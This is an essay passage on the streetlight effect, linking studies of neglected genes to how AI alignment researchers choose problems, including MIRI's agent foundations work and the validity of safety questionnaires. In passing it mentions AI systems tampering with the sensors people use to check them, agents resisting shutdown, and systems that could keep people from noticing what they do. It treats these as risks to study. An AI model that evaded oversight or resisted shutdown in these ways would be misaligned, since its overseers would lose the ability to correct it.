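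Diseases with medium leads might differ from the others in some hidden way. To address this, Hoelzemann and colleagues used scientists' tendency to start with genes that humans share with mice, which are cheaper to study. The number of those genes that are medium leads for a given disease is largely a matter of luck. This method gives a drop of 60 points, but its comparison group includes diseases that had their breakthrough before 2000, so the result isn't comparable with the 10.5-point drop. The database scores a gene partly by how many sources support its link to a disease, so the scores reflect how much attention the gene has received as well as its importance. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence than the genetic data.

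The same mechanism could easily operate in alignment research. A training method that makes today's models fairly well behaved would be like the ruby in the experiment if later systems needed something else. Safety findings are usually public, so whoever tries something new puts in the time and money, while everybody shares the benefit. But unlike the players in Vienna, who knew that a ruby was not a diamond, alignment researchers disagree about whether they have found a ruby or a diamond.

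### Why scientists neglect most genes

Convenience can shape a whole field for decades. In *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018) collected 430 measurable features of human genes, such as a gene's length, how much protein cells make from it and how well people tolerate mutations in it. They then trained a statistical model on some of 12,948 genes and used it to predict the number of publications about the others.

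The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers was 0.64, where 1 would mean the model put the genes in exactly the right order. With only 15 of the features, it was 0.61. Adding the number of publications about related genes in other organisms raised it to 0.87. History also matters, as genes that scientists had reported on by 1991 make up 16 percent of all genes but accounted for 49 percent of the literature in 2015.

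The most studied genes tend to be more important. They are three to five times as likely as the least studied to be sensitive to damaging mutations, or to have turned up in large searches for genes linked to human traits. But they receive 13 times as much attention. A similar model also predicted how much money the US National Institutes of Health spent on each gene, with a correlation of 0.70. Adding more than 3,000 features about known links to disease raised the correlation only to 0.73.

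This doesn't prove that the effort is misplaced. The man looking for his key shouldn't divide his search in proportion to where the key is likely to be, and biologists are right to consider which genes they have the tools to study. Some of the 15 features, such as how well a gene tolerates mutations, also indicate how important the gene is. But the imbalance has stayed the same since 2000, which is harder to explain because newer methods can measure nearly every gene at once.

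*Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) examines 148 studies that measured which genes become more or less active under some condition, to find out where neglected genes drop out of research. The studies found changes in 18,295 genes and named 161 of them in their titles or abstracts. An abstract has no room for thousands of genes, but the ones chosen were overwhelmingly those that were already well studied. Later papers that cited these studies showed much the same preference. The streetlight effect therefore appeared when scientists wrote up their results, even though their experiments had found changes in almost all genes.

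Fear of being ignored doesn't seem to justify favouring popular genes. Since 2001, articles about less popular genes have tended to collect more citations than articles about popular ones, though Richardson and colleagues found no clear difference for large-scale experiments like these. Of 45 factors proposed as explanations, 33 were associated with which genes researchers named, including practical ones such as whether a catalogue of laboratory materials offers a ready-made copy of the gene.

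An uneven distribution of effort is a reason to look for a streetlight effect, but it doesn't prove there is one. *Streetlight Effect in PubPeer Comments* examined a website where scientists criticise published papers. Journals that anyone can read for free were 33 percent more common there than among journals worldwide, which suggests that critics look where access is easiest. But after normalising the figures, the researchers found no such effect.

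### MIRI and its reviewers

The original complaint about alignment research was mainly about MIRI. In 2014 Soares and his colleague Benja Fallenstein set out MIRI's technical agenda, which it later called "agent foundations". They asked how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent itself, how it should make decisions, how confident it should be in mathematical claims it hasn't had time to check, and how it could trust its successors.

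MIRI openly chose to search under the streetlight by making it a rule to pick problems that people could already work on mathematically. These problems were not easy to solve. They appealed to MIRI because a precise question has a clear standard for a correct answer, rather than because they promised quick results.

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked outside academics and its own technical advisers to assess a selection of MIRI's papers. Open Philanthropy compared the work they reviewed to what a bright graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. It had strong reservations and doubted that the research would do much to reduce the risks from AI, but still gave MIRI $500,000.

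In 2017, Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published a personal assessment of MIRI's work on ideal agents. He put the chance that it would apply to real systems at perhaps 25 percent. He thought it more likely that training systems to reason by learning from people would be a better approach. He also counted MIRI's limited support among AI researchers against its approach, but gave the approach credit because MIRI's staff were thoughtful and had been right about other things.

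Later that year Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main change was that a respected machine-learning researcher had written a very favourable review of MIRI's 2016 paper on "logical induction". The paper describes a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, such that no efficient strategy for betting at those probabilities can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical overall, but it thought the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, partly because the work was so unlike other safety research.

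These reviewers doubted that MIRI's results would carry over to advanced AI. They didn't accuse MIRI of choosing problems because they were comfortable to work on, and MIRI had never claimed that advanced AI would look like its models. A 25 percent chance that the results carry over is high enough to justify some of the work if there is time for it to become useful.

In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. In June its agent foundations team left to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Yudkowsky and Soares, who had sponsored the team, had become pessimistic about getting significant results from such work soon enough. Their judgement depends as much on how soon they expect dangerous AI as on their view of research into ideal agents, so somebody who expects dangerous AI to take decades longer could reasonably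 decide otherwise.

The decision probably influenced people who had never examined the research. A reader commenting on *The Field of AI Alignment*, an essay from later that year, argued that any serious approach to alignment depends on the broad goals of agent foundations. But the reader thought that after MIRI "essentially declared defeat", many people concluded that anything similar was doomed. If so, they drew a strong conclusion from one organisation's experience.

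### How researchers now divide their effort

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a detailed survey of the field, estimates how many people work on different approaches. Its largest estimate, more than 500 people "in some sense", is for what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model's behaviour by further training on its outputs. This figure counts members of the teams that prepare AI companies' models for release. The review estimates that 10 to 50 people work on making models forget dangerous knowledge. On the project's website, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) estimates that 2 to 20 people work on using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

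Even if 50 researchers worked full-time on agent foundations, which is a generous guess and more than MIRI ever employed on them, iterative alignment alone would have ten times as many. The original complaint therefore now applies to at most a small minority of alignment researchers, the group that has the least effort to spare.

Ideas from the theory of ideal agents have meanwhile moved into work on trained models, which a count of only the work labelled "agent foundations" would miss. Arb Research lists an agenda that grew out of Mazeika and colleagues' work and uses utility functions to analyse and control the values of language models. It also lists agendas on agents that aim for a good enough result instead of the best one, and on reward learning that still works when designers have specified the goal badly. Michael Cohen, whose argument about tampering with rewards concerned ideal agents,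 is among the researchers listed on that last agenda.

Some recent theory also starts from trained networks. The UK's AI Security Institute, in its research agenda on *Learning Theory*, asks how training shapes what a model does in new situations, and hopes to use the answers to control the model. This mathematics concerns the systems companies are building, so neither version of the streetlight complaint obviously applies. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme is another sign that support for proofs hasn't disappeared, though its proofs are not about ideal agents.

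Surveys like this are also subject to the streetlight effect. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and relied on public material. They admit that they mostly capture "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that can already be written up as a paper, so the survey is likely to miss early theoretical work. Another page of the project, *Orthodox Problems* (2025), counts the agendas that address each difficulty on a list David Dalrymple drew up in 2023. It finds 24 for the difficulty of specifying human values and 6 for the tendency of goal-directed agents to resist being shut down or changed. These counts are a poor measure of effort, because an agenda can involve two people or two hundred, but they fit the suspicion that researchers crowd into some hard problems and avoid others.

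### The opposite complaint

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), John Wentworth, a theoretical alignment researcher, extends that suspicion to most of the field, arguing that researchers now work on problems because they are easy rather than because humanity's survival depends on them. He attributes this mainly to selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers.

Alice spends a few months on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI to reveal what it knows even when the sensors people rely on no longer show the truth. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob spends the same months on debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a judge. He gets some small results, so he carries on, and funders continue to support him. It is easier to see that Bob is producing something than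 to measure whether his work makes humanity safer.

A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 people enter the field, half of them working on hard problems and half on easy ones. After a few months, 10 percent of the first group and 80 percent of the second have results, and everyone else leaves. Of the 45 who remain, 40 work on easy problems, even if nobody was lazy or dishonest.

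Wentworth adds that AI companies have a reason to favour comfortable theories, because a chief executive who wants to win the race to advanced AI will prefer a safety researcher whose views seem compatible with racing. He also thinks that individual researchers avoid hard problems. One of his imaginary researchers realises that an AI might tamper with the sensors people would use to check on it. She wonders for a few seconds whether anyone could solve the problem without trustworthy feedback, sees no way to begin, and goes back to something easier. She later justifies this, for example on the grounds that future AI systems will deal with the hard part.

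Part of his remedy is to recruit people with roughly the skill of a physics PhD graduate, because in his experience they can see where to start. He also wants them to form a community largely separate from the existing field.

The selection argument is plausible, and the genetic studies show that a similar imbalance can last for decades in a much larger science. But as Wentworth points out, the argument applies equally whether the easy problems are trivial or vital, so it can explain a bias only once other evidence has established that the bias exists. It also applies to theorists. A student who proves a theorem about AIXI has a publishable result, while one who tries to work out what goals a trained network has may have nothing to publish for years.

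The argument about flinching is weaker. Wentworth expects anyone who is flinching to replace each refuted justification with another, so no reply could count against him. He assumes that most of the field is searching in the wrong place and refers readers elsewhere for the reasons, including to an essay by Soares. Soares argues that a system's abilities may at some point improve very quickly and carry over to many new tasks, while whatever made it well behaved does not. If Soares is right, researchers may learn little about the systems that matter from experiments on today's models, and most of the work Wentworth criticises is an example of the streetlight effect.

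The opposing view is that researchers moved to experiments because the evidence changed. Early arguments about dangerous AI relied on analogies with evolution and on agents with unlimited computing power or a sharp boundary between themselves and the world. Neural networks have neither property, and researchers could examine and alter their internals. On this view, the streetlight effect applied to theory instead, because theory is more fun to discuss than experiments are to run and people were reluctant to abandon it after years of work. Each side can therefore attribute the other's choice of methods to psychological bias, so these explanations give little reason to prefer either view.

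Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a more substantial reason for experiments in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He noted that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from trial and error, often with crude tricks, and he expected the same of alignment. He was criticising a mathematical project by Paul Christiano, who had himself earlier argued for studying systems built with current methods. Deep learning's record is a fair guide to what will make models work better, but it is less reliable for safety. Developers could see at once whether a trick had improved a model's performance, but they may not be able to see whether it has made a very capable model trustworthy.

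In a later review of the year's best posts, one reader of Wentworth's essay argued that much of what he calls streetlighting is correctly prioritising tractable problems. The same reader wrote that Wentworth was wrong about newcomers' technical background, and that in many fields a few people do good work even though most work is poor. Another reader found his account of the problem insightful, but thought that people with good research taste could do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without aiming directly at the hardest problem.

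The example of the key shows how people could disagree this sharply without anyone being biased. Someone who thinks the key is 90 percent likely to be in the dark should search once in the light before trying the dark, while someone who thinks both places are equally likely should search four times in the light first. Wentworth's critics mostly expect dangerous systems to resemble current ones, so they have good reason to keep searching in the light for longer.

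That expectation has become easier to defend. When MIRI wrote its agenda, no trained system could have planned an attack like the one on Hugging Face. Researchers can now study some of the behaviour people were worried about. But people noticed what these agents did, whereas Wentworth is concerned about systems that could prevent people from noticing.

### Asking a model what it would do

*The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a talk by a philosopher at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, makes a narrower complaint about safety tests that describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do or what it values. Researchers can easily run thousands of these tests in a day. The philosopher argues that the tests lack "construct validity", meaning they don't measure what people use them to measure.

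An agent built on a language model receives different inputs than a model answering a questionnaire does, can take different actions, and sees the results of those actions. The processing inside the model is probably different too. Relying on a questionnaire also means assuming that the model can predict its own behaviour and will report it accurately. People often can't do this, and psychologists have learned not to rely on what someone claims they would do in an emergency. The talk also argues that teaching a model to give good answers about imaginary situations may not change how an agent based on that model acts in real ones.

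Zhou and Ackerman's experiment supports this complaint, since the preferences that models expressed did not predict how hard they worked. It also shows the remedy, which is to run the quick test and the realistic one on the same models and compare the results. Suppose a model claims in 95 of 100 described situations that it would report a security flaw, but does so in only 60 when researchers put it in those situations as an agent. The questionnaire would be a poor guide to that behaviour. If the two numbers stayed close across many models and situations, the questionnaire would be a quick and useful warning.

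Researchers also run tests other than questionnaires. The shallow review's page on *Evals* (2025) lists 34 papers about whether models have particular abilities or tendencies, 13 about whether they can complete long tasks on their own, which requires letting the model act, and 11 about whether they understand their own situation. So the complaint is strong against conclusions about agents that rest only on questionnaires, but weaker against safety testing in general.

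### Telling bias from specialisation

A researcher may work only on proofs, or only on experiments, simply because that is what they are good at. Outsiders can observe most of the evidence that would distinguish this from a streetlight effect, without guessing at anyone's motives.

The clearest sign of a streetlight effect is that researchers can't explain how their results would help with other systems, or what evidence would show that they won't. "It will reduce our confusion" is one explanation, but it is hard to see what could count against it. Soares's claim that practical methods will inherit the problems of the ideals they approximate is better, because people can check whether trained systems approximate those ideals. The preference tests suggest that they do for some kinds of choice and not for others. Experimenters should likewise explain why a safeguard that works on one model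 would work on a much more capable one. Researchers can test that explanation on each new generation of models, and a safeguard that weakened every time would suggest that it won't transfer.

Another sign is a rule for when to stop. In Wentworth's example, Alice stops because she has no results and Bob continues because he has some. This rule steers everyone towards easy problems, so a better one would depend on whether the work has produced tools that help with harder problems. Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers moved in this direction in 2025 when they turned from whole models to test tasks. They had tried the harder problem for years and could explain why they were changing course, as researchers should after a failed search, though a critic could call the change a retreat to easier problems. MIRI also changed course, but apparently when its leaders lost confidence and not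 at a point they had chosen in advance.

The field as a whole should be judged by how widely its researchers spread their work across different approaches. If thirteen people were looking for the key at once, one should search under the lamp and the other twelve in the dark. Seeing one person under the lamp would therefore be no evidence of a mistake, but seeing all thirteen there would be, unless they had good reason to think the key was nearby.

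Researchers who choose their own projects won't necessarily spread sensibly across approaches, as the experiment in Vienna showed. Hoelzemann and colleagues suggest that organisations should sometimes hold back early results so that researchers don't all pursue the first decent lead. This is risky in safety research, where outsiders need to find mistakes, and MIRI, which kept most of its research private from 2018, did not get the breakthrough it hoped for. Paying people to explore is simpler. An explorer in the model gives up 2.4 and creates expected gains of 9 for the group, so a funder who covers the 2.4 makes everyone better off. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was partly a payment for exploration.

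The same reasoning favours small, unfashionable projects today, whether theoretical or experimental. One more person may add a good deal to a group of ten, but probably adds little to iterative alignment, where more than 500 people already work. This holds only if the smaller project has some realistic chance of helping. In the streetlight example, the dark part of the street deserved twelve searches because the key was probably there.
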